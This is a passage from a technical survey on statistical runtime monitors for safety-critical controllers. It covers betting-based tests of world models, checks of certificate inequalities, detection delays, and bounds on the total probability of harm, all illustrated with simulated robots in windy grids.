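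The table also shows that if each failure is a crash, a monitor that counts failures needs four crashes to detect that the true rate is ten times the assumed one. Engineers can instead monitor a more common event that tends to precede a crash, such as hard braking. But they must then also assume how often hard braking leads to a crash, and data on that are as scarce as crashes.

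## Testing a whole world model against what happens

The designer of the ratio test for the two winds knew the real wind, but a monitor of a whole world model has to detect departures from the model that nobody has described in advance. Statisticians build such tests by imagining a gambler who bets against the model. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces this idea back at least to Jean Ville in 1939.

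### Betting against a model

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at every step. A bet e assigns a nonnegative payoff e(x) to each possible next observation x. Observing x multiplies the gambler's wealth by e(x), so the wealth after t steps is the product of the t payoffs. The gambler may base each bet on everything observed so far, but the bet must be fair, meaning that its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution the model allows for the next observation. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent.

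The ratio test was a bet of this kind. It multiplied the stake by 1.8 after a slip and by 0.73 after an intended move, so the expected multiplier under the model was 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 0.73 ≈ 1.

By Ville's inequality, if the model is accurate, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the gambler stops betting once the wealth reaches 1/α. Keeping the money is also a fair bet, so the expected wealth remains at most 1. If the gambler reaches 1/α with probability p, those runs alone contribute at least p/α to the expected wealth. No run can contribute a negative amount, so p/α ≤ 1 and p ≤ α. This argument holds for any number of steps, so the bound covers an unlimited run. Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin because a gambler who keeps playing until he has won the casino's entire capital will probably fail.

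An ordinary significance test gives no such protection if a monitor repeats it after every step. Scientists make the same mistake when they collect data until a result looks significant. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

The true false-alarm probability is usually below α. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, calculate the difference exactly. For an alarm threshold b and a run of N steps, they prove that, if the model is accurate,

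1 = b × P(alarm within N steps) + V + D + R.

Here V is the expected amount by which the wealth overshoots the threshold, D is the expected loss from bets whose expected payoff is below 1, and R is the expected wealth left in runs without an alarm. In the ratio test with b = 100, D is zero and R shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Only a slip can trigger the alarm, and each slip multiplies the wealth by 1.8, so the wealth at the alarm is between 100 and 180. The actual false-alarm probability is therefore between 1/180 (0.56 per cent) and 1/100 (1 per cent).

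The same identity gives the miss probability γ. When the wealth is a likelihood ratio, as it is here, R equals γ for the real wind. Engineers can therefore calculate γ for a particular departure before the robot encounters it.

### The windy line world

The ratio test's bet is no longer fair under the interval model of Kurečka and colleagues, which allows success probabilities from 0.65 to 0.85. At 0.65, the expected payoff is 0.35 × 1.8 + 0.65 × 0.73 ≈ 1.11, so a gambler could make money even though the model is accurate.

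Kurečka and colleagues give the example of a robot that always steps right and a bet that pays 1.1 for an intended move and 0.4 for a slip. Under the model, the expected payoff is highest when the success probability is 0.85. It is then 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1, so the bet is fair. In the real wind, rightward moves succeed with probability 0.95. Because payoffs multiply, the long-run growth rate of the wealth is the average logarithm of the payoff, 0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045 per step. The monitor's threshold for the logarithm of the wealth is ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 67 steps to reach.

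A bet that pays 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18 for an intended move and nothing for a slip is also fair, and in the real wind its expected payoff is 1.12, compared with 1.065 for the first bet. But a single slip wipes out the gambler's wealth for good. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if the first 19 moves all succeed, which has a probability of 38 per cent. Otherwise it never raises one. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm", and designers avoid it by maximising the average logarithm of the payoff instead of the average payoff.

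The best bet divides each outcome's real probability by its probability under the closest distribution the model allows. The closest distribution is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of that ratio under the real probabilities. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe the resulting growth rate as that of an oracle who knows the true distribution. For rightward moves, the closest allowed success probability is 0.85. The best bet multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 after a success and by 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33 after a failure, so the stake grows from 1 to 20 in about 59 steps.

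The wind is harder to detect for the robot in the corridor, which always steps left. Its real success probability is 0.55, and the closest value the model allows is 0.65, so the best growth rate is only 0.021. The alarm takes about 140 moves, or six crossings, and any falls during that delay count towards the total risk. If the model allowed only the value 0.75, the best bet would take 32 moves. Widening the model to an interval makes it more likely to include the real wind, but detection takes over four times as long when the wind is outside the interval.

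No other test could do much better. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for systems whose next state depends only on the current one. Any test that is certain to detect a departure eventually has an expected alarm time of at least ln(1/α)/D, minus a constant that does not depend on α. D is the divergence between the real next-step probabilities and those of the closest allowed model, averaged over the states according to how often the system visits them, which the monitor does not influence. If the wind blew in only one cell in a hundred, and the robot visited all cells equally often, detection would take about a hundred times as long as if it blew in every cell.

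### Learning how to bet

A real monitor has to learn good bets while the robot moves. Kurečka and colleagues compare several ways of doing this, with α set to 5 per cent and a robot that moves along a line of 13 cells, stepping left 90 per cent of the time. The table shows roughly how many steps each monitor takes on average to raise an alarm.

| Monitor | What its bets depend on | Steps with the best fixed settings | Steps while learning |
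|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The real wind | 130 | None needed |
| Coordinate-based | Predicted probabilities and position | 175 | 350 |
| Score-based | Predicted probabilities only | 650 | 1,200 |
| Transition-wise | Current cell, action and next cell | 130 in principle | 2,100 |

The transition-wise monitor estimates the probabilities separately for each cell and action. Its bets eventually become as good as the ideal ones, but it has to learn the effect of the same wind 26 times. The score-based monitor has only a few settings to learn, so it finds its best bet sooner. However, it can bet only on the less likely outcome, whatever its direction. This still makes some money because the robot usually steps left, and the less likely outcome is then a slip to the right, which the wind makes more common.

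The coordinate-based monitor can bet directly on the robot ending up further right, and it combines the evidence from all the cells. This suits the example well because the wind adds 0.2 to the chance of moving right in every cell. A wind that changed direction from cell to cell would favour the transition-wise monitor. Choosing the features therefore means guessing what kind of error the model contains.

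To learn the settings, the coordinate-based monitor splits its initial wealth equally among 300 gamblers, each with different randomly chosen settings, and adds up their winnings. The total is fair because an average of fair bets is fair. It is always at least 1/300 of what the best gambler would have made with all the initial wealth. In the worst case, that gambler has to multiply its money by 6,000 instead of 20, which takes about three times as long.

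Kurečka and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many gamblers, the logarithm of the wealth falls behind the logarithm of the wealth under any fixed setting by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The relative delay in raising the alarm therefore disappears as α approaches zero. At an α of 5 per cent, learning still doubled the time to an alarm, from 175 to 350 steps.

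Sethi and colleagues also give a test that reaches their lower bound as α approaches zero. When Kurečka and colleagues tried it on windy grids, it did not detect the wind in a single run of 10,000 steps. A proof that a test is optimal in the limit may be of little use in predicting how it performs at the α an engineer would choose.

### Why betting is enough

Kurečka and colleagues prove that for every monitor with a false-alarm probability of at most α, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that raises its alarm no later on any sequence of observations possible under the model. An observation that the model rules out is reason for an immediate alarm. The result holds if the distributions allowed at each step form a polytope, meaning the set of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. An interval for each probability gives such a set.

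For example, suppose a slip has probability 1/4 in the model, and the rule is "raise an alarm if the first five moves are all slips". The rule's false-alarm probability is 1/1,024. A gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 can reproduce the rule by staking everything on a slip each time, where a win multiplies the stake by 4. Five slips in a row bring the gambler's wealth to 1,024, and an intended move at any point reduces it to zero.

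The same approach works for more complicated rules. Here the gambler's wealth is the highest probability, under any continuation the model allows, that the original monitor will ever raise its alarm, divided by α. This wealth is at most 1 at the start, because the monitor's false-alarm probability is at most α, and it is 1/α when the alarm is raised. It cannot grow on average under the model, because the highest probability already allows for the worst next step, so a sequence of fair bets produces it.

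This reasoning requires that the probabilities in the model can vary freely within their range from step to step. Suppose instead that the model's success probability is constant but can have any value from 0 to 1. A bet then has to be fair even if an intended move is certain, and even if a slip is certain, so neither payoff can exceed 1. A robot that slipped on exactly every second move for a thousand moves would provide overwhelming evidence against the model, but no gambler could profit from it. Ramdas and colleagues describe a remedy called an e-process, in which a separate gambler bets against each possible value of the success probability and only the poorest gambler's wealth counts.

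The theorem shows that a good enough betting monitor exists, but not how to find it. A monitor can also satisfy a guarantee about false alarms without detecting anything. For example, a gambler who always bets at a payoff of 1 never raises an alarm.

### Results on 925 cases

Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 18 standard models of protocols and other random processes, and on five windy grids. They distorted the probabilities in the standard models in nine ways, for example by swapping the largest and smallest, and left the wind out of the grid models. Counting single-valued and interval versions of each model, they tested 925 cases, each with 300 runs of 10,000 steps. When the model was accurate, the share of false alarms stayed below 5 per cent in every case.

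The model was undistorted in 90 of the cases. The other 835 cases contained 210,221 runs in which the ideal monitor raised an alarm. Of these runs, the transition-wise monitor missed 21.5 per cent and a score-based monitor missed 15.8 per cent. The new mixture monitor, which used only the predicted probabilities as features, missed 5.0 per cent.

These shares leave out the runs in which even the ideal monitor raised no alarm. In 58 of the 835 cases, the interval was wide enough to include the real environment, so there was nothing to detect. The other 777 cases had 233,100 runs, and the ideal monitor missed about a tenth of them. If those missed runs are included, the mixture monitor may have missed as many as 14 per cent.

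On the grids, adding the robot's coordinates as features let the mixture monitor detect nearly twice as many runs. It then detected 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise monitor, which did well mainly on small models whose states the system visits repeatedly.

All the departures in these experiments began at the first step. A later departure can take much longer to detect, because the gambler loses money while the model is accurate. In the corridor, the logarithm of the ratio test's wealth falls by about 0.086 per move under the model. If the wind starts after 1,000 calm moves, the gambler needs about 940 more moves to recover the losses and reach a wealth of 20, instead of the 32 moves needed when the wind blows from the start.

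A gambler can limit this problem by reserving part of the initial wealth for each possible change time ν, for instance a share of 1/(ν(ν + 1)), since these shares add up to 1. The share for ν = 1,000 is about one millionth, so it has to grow 20 million-fold, but this takes only about 180 moves. The false-alarm probability over the whole run is still at most α. Kurečka and colleagues point to a related tool, the e-detector, which is built from a betting test and looks for changes at an unknown time.

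### Estimating how well a model predicts

Henzinger and colleagues assume that all models are wrong. If so, a sufficiently sensitive test of a single model will always end in an alarm. Interval models are one response. Henzinger and colleagues instead score how well the model predicts and let the user decide what is good enough. They call this alignment monitoring, where "alignment" means agreement between a model and reality.

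Before each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state. After the step, the monitor scores this prediction, commonly with the Brier score. This is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the observed state counts as 1 and all others as 0. Lower scores are better. In the corridor, the single-valued model predicts an intended move with probability 0.75, so it scores 0.125 when the move succeeds and 1.125 when the robot slips. Its expected score is 0.375 if the model is accurate, but 0.575 for leftward moves in the real wind.

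The monitor reports an interval around the average score so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen error probability, the interval contains the true average expected score at every step of the run. This holds even if the environment changes, but it covers only predictions the model has already made. With δ at 5 per cent, the formula gives an interval that excludes 0.375 after about 280 moves in the real wind. The best bet takes 32 moves, but it has the advantage of knowing the wind.

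A score of 0.575 means little on its own, because even a perfect model of the real wind would score 0.495. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also offer a differential monitor, which estimates the difference between the scores of two models. They tried it on eight standard models, with five runs of up to 1,000 steps each. When they replaced the probabilities with their inverses, so that rare events became common, the monitor identified the original as better after 29 to 52 observations on average. With random errors of up to 0.05, it took 71 to 105 observations for five of the models and was inconclusive for the other three, which were the smallest. The random errors also gave some probability to moves that never happen, which distorts a model with hundreds of states far more than one with four.

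### Errors that cancel out

Suppose the robot in the windy line world steps left and right equally often. Its leftward moves slip more often than the model predicts, giving an expected Brier score of 0.575. Its rightward moves slip less often because the wind helps them, giving an expected score of 0.175. The model's slip probability is wrong for every move, but the errors cancel in the averages. The robot slips on 25 per cent of its moves overall, as predicted, and the average expected score is 0.375, the same as if the model were accurate.

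Kurečka and colleagues show that no bet based only on the predicted probabilities can detect this wind, however long the run. In their experiments on the grids, a monitor using the Brier score missed 93 per cent of the runs that the ideal monitor detected. The mixture monitor that missed only 5.0 per cent of runs overall cannot detect this wind either unless it also uses the coordinates.

The differential monitor could detect the error if the second model included the wind, since that model's average score would be 0.295. But someone would have to suspect the wind first. An easier precaution is to divide the initial wealth among several betting monitors with different features. Ramdas and colleagues note that averaging is valid even when the bets depend on the same data. With three monitors, the alarm sounds no later than when the most successful one reaches three times the usual threshold.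 For the ideal monitor in the 13-cell example, that would add about 50 steps. The combination still misses any error that all three monitors miss.

A monitor of the whole model can also be too sensitive to errors that don't matter. Henzinger and colleagues give an example with a group of safe states that, according to the model, the system can never leave. An unexpected move within the group is harmless, but one out of it can reduce the probability of staying safe from 0.9 to zero. Their weighted monitor lets the user give more weight to the predictions and outcomes that affect safety. In a simulation of this example, it distinguished the faulty model from the real system sooner than the unweighted monitor did. However, the user must choose the weights by hand, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled method for deriving them from a safety property. Giacobbe and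 colleagues don't need these weights because they apply betting tests directly to the conditions of a certificate.

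## Testing only the inequality the proof relies on

A monitor can ignore many harmless model errors if it tests only what the proof uses. Many proofs use only one fact from the model, an inequality about how a certificate changes from one step to the next.

### Where the proof uses the model

The barrier function for the corridor is a supermartingale certificate, a function of the state whose expected value after one step must not exceed its present value by more than an allowed amount. In a safety proof, the allowed amount is usually zero or a small constant c. In a proof that the system eventually reaches a target, it is negative, so the certificate must decrease on average.

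Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, give a short proof that this condition on single steps limits the risk of a whole run. Let pₖ(x) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state x. With no steps left, p₀(x) is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most B(x). Suppose pₖ(x) ≤ B(x) + ck in every state. From a safe state, pₖ₊₁(x) is the average of pₖ over the possible next states. This is at most the average of B over those states plus ck, which is at most B(x) + c(k + 1) by the certificate's condition. In an unsafe state, pₖ₊₁(x) is 1 and B(x) is at least 1, so the bound holds there too. Repeating the argument T times shows that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps from x₀ is at most B(x₀) + cT.

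This argument depends on the system's dynamics only through the average of B over the next states. If that average stays within its limit in the real environment, the bound holds there too, however wrong the model is in other respects.

In the corridor, a slip probability of s multiplies B by 1/3 + 8s/3 on average, which is at most 1 whenever s is at most 0.25. A wind towards the door would make slips rarer, so the bound of 1/243 would still hold, but a good monitor of the whole model would eventually raise an alarm. The bound would also hold if the wheels spun on half of the moves and left the robot where it was, because B doesn't change when the robot stays in its cell. Such moves are impossible in the model, so a monitor of the whole model would raise an alarm at the first one.

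### From a change in the certificate to a bet

Giacobbe and colleagues use the example of a robot that starts ten units from its target. In the model, each step moves it 0.01 units, forward with probability 3/4 and back with probability 1/4. The certificate f is the distance to the target, and the proof requires f to fall by at least 0.005 per step on average. In reality there is a hill between distances 7 and 3. The probability of slipping back rises from 1/4 at its edges to 1/4 + a at distance 5, where it is steepest.

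One slip proves nothing, since the model allows slips. The monitor therefore turns each step into a bet:

1. It calculates the corrected change D, which is the change in f minus the allowed change. A forward step gives −0.01 + 0.005 = −0.005, and a slip gives 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. If the inequality holds, the expected value of D is at most zero.
2. It divides D by a number b, chosen before the step so that D cannot be less than −b. The resulting score W is therefore at least −1. With b = 0.02, a forward step scores −1/4 and a slip scores 3/4. The mean score is zero on flat ground and a at the steepest point.
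3. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW, where λ is a stake between 0 and 1 that it also chose before the step. A stake of 0.4 multiplies the wealth by 0.9 after a forward step and by 1.3 after a slip.
4. It raises an alarm when its total wealth reaches 1/α.

The wealth can never become negative, and it cannot grow on average while the inequality holds, so Ville's inequality applies.

The designer still needs some knowledge of the robot to choose b. With b = 0.02, the designer has to know that no step takes the robot more than 0.025 units forward. If the designer knew only that the distance is never negative and that the allowed change is never above zero, the monitor would have to treat the allowed change as zero and use the present distance as b. If a were 0.25, the robot would then violate the inequality at the steepest point by making no progress on average. But its mean score there would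 be zero, so no bet could profit from the violation.

As with bets against a whole model, the monitor can divide its wealth among several strategies and keep a reserve for accounts it opens later. In most of the experiments, it opened new accounts every 256 observations, with half of the initial wealth going to the first set, a sixth to the second and a twelfth to the third. The reserve counts towards the total used for the alarm.

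Each strategy calculates which stake would have worked best on past scores. A uniform strategy weights all scores equally, a temporal one favours recent scores, and a spatial one favours scores from states near the current state.

Let Eₖ be the true expected change in f at step k, given the observations so far, minus the allowed change. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that

P(the monitor raises an alarm, and Eₖ ≤ 0 at every step k before the alarm) ≤ α.

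The proof uses a second monitor that stops betting just before the first step at which Eₖ is positive. Its wealth never grows on average, and it matches the real monitor's wealth in every run that the statement covers. If the inequality holds everywhere, the probability of any alarm is therefore at most α. The statement also covers a robot with a hill ahead of it. An alarm before the robot reaches the hill counts as false, even though the certificate's condition fails further on. After any step that violates the inequality, even slightly, the theorem does not bound the probability of later alarms.

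### How long detection takes

Giacobbe and colleagues also bound the miss probability γ. They consider a block of N observations under three conditions:

- The expected score at every observation, given everything seen before it, is at least m.
- No score is greater than 1.
- Some strategy has capital ρ at the start of the block and stakes m/2 at every observation in it.

The monitor then raises an alarm by the end of the block with probability at least 1 − γ, provided that

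N ≥ (8/m²) × ln(1/(αργ)).

With a stake of m/2, the logarithm of the strategy's capital grows by at least m²/4 per observation on average. The proof subtracts half of this growth, plus a fixed amount ln(1/γ), to allow for below-average growth. The rest must raise the capital from ρ to 1/α.

In the corridor, dividing the change in B by twice its present value gives a score of 1 for a slip and −1/3 for an intended move. The mean score in the real wind is 0.45 − 0.55/3 ≈ 0.27. With α = 5 per cent, γ = 10 per cent and all the capital in one strategy, the bound is about 600 moves, or 26 crossings. The monitor would usually be much faster, reaching the alarm threshold in about 96 moves with a stake of m/2 and 32 with a stake of 0.8. The larger stake has the same payoffs as the ratio test for the two winds, so testing only the inequality doesn't slow the detection of this wind.

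The designer doesn't know m, but can divide the capital among many constant stakes. This reduces ρ, but the effect is small because ρ appears only inside the logarithm. The first condition is harder to meet, since a robot that keeps moving on and off the hill never has a long enough block. The bound also doesn't cover the strategies in the experiments, because they vary their stakes.

### Violations that average out

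The experiments used a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent and 50 runs for each setting. One simulated system was a controller that brings a moving object to rest. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened its feedback by 20 per cent, the mean score was 0.038. All three kinds of strategy detected this change in every run, and the uniform one had a median delay of 2,241 observations. When they weakened the feedback by only 5 per cent, the mean score was 0.0096, and none of the strategies detected the change in more than 19 of the 50 runs. The 1/m² in the bound may explain this, because a mean score four times smaller should make the delay 16 times longer, or about 36,000 observations, and the runs ended after 32,768.

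In a simulated building, a heater that had lost some of its power violated the inequality at some temperatures but not at others:

| Loss of heating power | Observations that violate the inequality | Runs with an alarm, uniform or temporal | Runs with an alarm, spatial | Median delay, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 25 per cent | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 3,043 observations |
| 12 per cent | 38 per cent | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 732 observations |

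The average score over a whole run was negative in both cases, so a strategy that weighted all scores equally had no basis for betting. The spatial strategy could bet only at the temperatures where earlier scores had been high. It still needs enough visits to the bad region. In a system of two water tanks, random bursts of extra inflow caused violations at 5.5 per cent of observations in one setting and 11 per cent in another. The spatial strategy detected violations in none of the 50 runs in the first setting and in 34 runs in the second, where its median delay was 28,507 observations.

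Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 pairs of neural networks, each a controller and its certificate, under 48 disturbances. The spatial strategy raised an alarm in 43.1 per cent of runs, compared with about 11 per cent for the other two strategies. These percentages are not detection rates, because some runs without an alarm may have contained nothing to detect, and some alarms may have had nothing to do with the disturbance. The experimenters had slowed the simulated systems down to get longer runs, and they did not verify that the certificates were still valid at the slower speed, even without a disturbance.

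### When one step is enough

If the system has no randomness, a monitor can detect a violation in a single step. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use certificates that are positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A certificate may fall towards zero, but never at a rate greater than its current value. The monitor estimates this rate from two successive readings, and the error shrinks as the readings get closer together.

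They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others, with an unverified neural controller and certificate. The drone stayed out of unsafe states 93.99 per cent of the time, but the certificate met its condition on the rate only 45.38 per cent of the time. A fallback that took over at the first violation would have interrupted a lot of safe flying.

Yu and colleagues instead used the violations as training data. After they retrained both networks on the states the monitor had flagged, the condition on the rate held 90.66 per cent of the time and the drone was safe 99.13 per cent of the time. Retraining only on the unsafe states raised the safe share to 96.61 per cent. The violations therefore seem to contain useful information about danger, even though most were harmless. The retrained networks still have no guarantee, because the method assumes no knowledge of the drone's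 dynamics.

### Alarms without danger

A violated inequality is harmless if the proof assumed more than is necessary for safety. On a gentle hill with a = 0.0625, the hill robot's average progress at the steepest point falls from 0.005 to 0.00375 units per step. This violates the inequality, but the robot still reaches its target. The designer could have avoided such alarms by requiring average progress of only 0.001 units per step. That is still enough to prove that the robot arrives, and the robot meets this requirement on any hill with a up to 0.2.

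Cao and colleagues give a more extreme example. They added a random push to a simulated oscillator, which invalidated its certificate. Their monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of a million runs, yet the oscillator never left its safe region.

Alarms were more useful in their test of a simulated robot arm, which a neural network controlled in tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The researchers introduced faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant force on the hand. Without a monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. With a monitor whose alarms locked the joints, it left in 19. Locking the joints prevented few task completions because the faults had already ruined most of the tasks. The arm completed 12 tasks without the monitor and 10 with it.

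To get this result, Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the bound on the false-alarm probability from 10 to about 27 per cent. With the usual constant threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. In some of the runs that the monitor missed, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

### Regions the system has not visited

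The bound B(x₀) requires the inequality to hold in every safe state the system might reach, but a monitor gathers evidence only in the states the system visits. Suppose the corridor is calm except in the last two cells before the stairwell, where a gust always pushes the robot towards the edge. Only about one crossing in 27 gets that far, and every one that does ends in a fall, so the probability of a fall is nine times the proved bound. The other crossings give no evidence of the gust. A strategy that bets only in those two cells can bet on just two slips before the fall. A fair bet on a slip multiplies the wealth by at most 4, so the wealth reaches at most 16, below the 20 needed for an alarm at α = 5 per cent.

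A simple strategy that would still raise an alarm in time is to use the ratio B(x)/B(x₀) as the monitor's wealth. Cao and colleagues point out that the ratio can serve this purpose because it does not grow on average while the inequality holds. In the corridor, it reaches 27 when the robot is two cells from the stairwell. A robot that moves one cell at a time has to pass through that cell before it falls, so the alarm always comes first, whatever the wind. If the model is accurate, the probability of a false alarm is about 3.7 per cent. In the real wind, which blows along the whole corridor, about 43 per cent of crossings would trigger the alarm.

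This works because B is very small at the start. If B(x₀) were 0.1, B would have to reach 2 before the alarm, but the unsafe region may begin where B is 1. In one of the systems that Cao and colleagues tested, B started relatively high, and this simple strategy's alarm rate exceeded α from only 24 per cent of the starting states, compared with 79 per cent for a strategy that adapted its stakes.

A monitor of the whole model has no evidence about unvisited regions either, but it does react to harmless errors that may be signs of dangerous ones. Wheels that spin on the spot do not affect the inequality in the corridor, but they may mean that the floor is slippery and the brakes won't hold when the fallback needs them. Designers who want both kinds of evidence can run both monitors and divide α between them. An alarm from the whole-model monitor might then trigger an inspection instead of an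 immediate stop.

Another approach is to check the certificate in states that the system has not reached yet. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do this in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. At each step, their monitor calculates a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a given time, and verifies the neural certificate near the part of its boundary that lies in this region. This took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, while the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds. An attempt to verify one of the certificates over the whole state space had not finished after two hours. The monitor found a violation of that certificate in 5 of 323 runs when it predicted 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 of them when it predicted 20 seconds ahead. Both the prediction and the verification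 rely on the model of the satellite's motion, so the method can find errors in the certificate before the satellite reaches them, but it can't detect forces that the model leaves out.

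## Adding up the total probability of failure

The proof limits harm while the model is accurate, and the tests limit false alarms and, under some conditions, the detection delay. To bound harm in the real world, we have to list every way harm can occur in a monitored system and add up the probabilities. The works discussed so far don't contain this sum, so we derive it here, along with estimates of how much risk the delay adds. Each step is standard.

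### Four ways to come to harm

Suppose a run lasts T steps. The world follows the model until the change time ν, the monitor raises its alarm at τ, and the system then needs r steps to hand over to the fallback. If harm occurs by step T, at least one of these events has happened:

- Harm occurred before ν, with the main controller in charge. The proof bounds this probability by η.
- No alarm came within N steps of ν. This is the miss probability γ.
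- The alarm came within N steps, but harm occurred between ν and the handover. Call this probability H.
- Harm occurred after the fallback had taken over. Call this probability F.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events depend on each other. This rule is called the union bound, and here it gives

P(harm by step T) ≤ η + γ + H + F.

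The designer can choose any window length N, but a longer window lowers the miss probability γ and raises H. For the monitor of the certificate's inequality in the corridor, with α = 5 per cent, the detection bound of Giacobbe and colleagues gives a window of about 600 moves for γ = 10 per cent, 855 for 1 per cent and 1,114 for 0.1 per cent. If the probability of harm in the real wind is at most 0.0001 per move (the actual corridor is far more dangerous), the sum of γ and H is 16.0, 9.6 or 11.2 per cent respectively, so a miss probability of about 1 per cent is the best choice.

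### Harm before the change

The bound η applies to a run that follows the model for all T steps, but the real run stops following it at ν. We can still use the proof by considering a second run that is identical to the real one before ν and follows the model from then on. This spliced run follows the model at every step, so its probability of harm within T steps is at most η. The two runs share every step before ν, so the probability of harm before ν is the same in both, and it is at most η.

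Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove the middle step for independent observations as a lemma in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*. The lemma states that any event determined by the observations before the change has exactly the same probability as it would without a change. The argument still holds if there is a false alarm before ν, because we can splice at the handover instead and imagine that the main controller had stayed in charge.

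The change time ν may depend on what the robot does, for example if the wind blows only beyond a certain window. But ν has to be the first step whose probabilities, given everything before it, differ from the model's. If slips become more common an hour before a storm breaks, ν is an hour before the storm.

If the model is wrong from the start, ν is 1 and there are no earlier steps in which harm could occur, so the proof contributes nothing to the bound. Safety then depends entirely on the monitor and the fallback. This was the case in the experiments of Kurečka and colleagues.

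### What the false-alarm probability measures

The sum leaves out α, the probability of a false alarm, because a false alarm can cause harm only if the fallback then fails. Otherwise it just wastes time and money by stopping a system that was working as modelled. If the model is accurate throughout and the fallback fails with probability f after taking over, the total probability of harm is at most η + αf. With α at 5 per cent and f at 1 per cent, false alarms add 0.05 percentage points to this bound.

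Allowing more false alarms can make a system safer, because the monitor then raises an alarm on less evidence. The ratio test for the two winds takes about 50 moves to do so at α = 1 per cent, but about 25 at α = 10 per cent.

The value α is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when the model is accurate. The probability that the model is accurate when there is no alarm also depends on how many departures the monitor misses and how plausible the model was beforehand. A quiet monitor with α = 5 per cent therefore does not show that the model is accurate with 95 per cent probability.

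Suppose engineers give the model a 50 per cent chance of being accurate. The monitor stays silent in 95 per cent of runs if the model is accurate and, because it misses 90 per cent of departures, in 90 per cent of runs if it isn't. A silent run then raises the engineers' confidence from 50 to only 51 per cent. If the monitor missed 10 per cent of departures instead, a silent run would raise their confidence to 90 per cent. But if they had started at 10 per cent, even this better monitor would raise it to only 51 per cent.

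### How short the delay can be

No test can make the detection delay as short as we like. In 1971, Lorden considered tests that run for at least A steps on average before a false alarm. He measured their delay by what *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls the "worst-worst-case" average, which assumes the least favourable change time and the least favourable observations before it. For large A, this delay is at least about

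ln(A)/D,

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and the modelled probabilities. The formula has the same form as the limit that Sethi and colleagues prove, with A in place of 1/α.

In the corridor, D is 0.094 per move, so a monitor that averages a million moves between false alarms needs about 147 moves, or more than six crossings, to detect the wind. Other changes are much easier to detect. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates that when a language model starts to make things up, D is 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word), which would allow detection within a token or two.

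Ram and Ramdas extend the limit to a set of models by replacing D with the divergence from the closest model in the set. If the corridor model allows success probabilities from 0.65 to 0.85, the limit rises from 147 moves to about 650. They also give a test that reaches the limit for large A when the model specifies only an upper bound on the mean of some bounded quantity. A monitor of a certificate's inequality tests this kind of bound, but their theorem requires independent observations, and the monitor's observations rarely are.

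In most control systems, each reading depends on the ones before it. According to *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023), Lai proved that Lorden's limit also holds for dependent observations if the evidence accumulates at a steady rate. It is unclear whether his results cover a departure that grows stronger after it begins, such as the signal from an approaching object.

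The best-known test that reaches Lorden's limit is CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. Like the ratio test, it adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, but it resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. A long calm period therefore can't leave a large negative total that delays later detection. However, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) point out in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* that CUSUM with a fixed threshold is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

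Huang and Veeravalli instead limit the probability of a false alarm during a run of T steps. They ask for the smallest number of steps within which the test detects a change with a stated probability, whenever the change occurs. In the notation used here, they look for the smallest N for a given α and γ. They prove that for long runs N is at least about

(ln T + ln(1/α) + ln(1 − α − γ))/K,

where K is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio in the real world. K is always larger than D, and in the corridor it is 0.19. With α = 5 per cent, γ = 10 per cent and a run of a million moves, N has to be at least about 86.

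They also modify CUSUM so that its threshold rises with the logarithm of time, which keeps the false-alarm probability below α for a run of any length. One version takes about 184 moves to detect a wind that starts after 1,000 calm moves, almost the same as a gambler who reserves some wealth for every possible change time.

### Harm rate times mean delay

The simplest way to estimate H is to assume that, at every step between the change and the handover, the probability of harm given everything that has happened so far is at most h. A step can add to the risk only if the main controller is still in charge. The expected number of such steps is the mean delay plus r, so the probability of harm during them is at most h × (mean delay + r). This estimate already includes late alarms, so it replaces both H and γ in the sum.

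Take h = 0.0001 and the mean delays that Kurečka and colleagues measured on the line of 13 cells, and ignore the reaction time:

| Monitor | Mean delay | Harm during the delay, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 130 steps | 1.3% |
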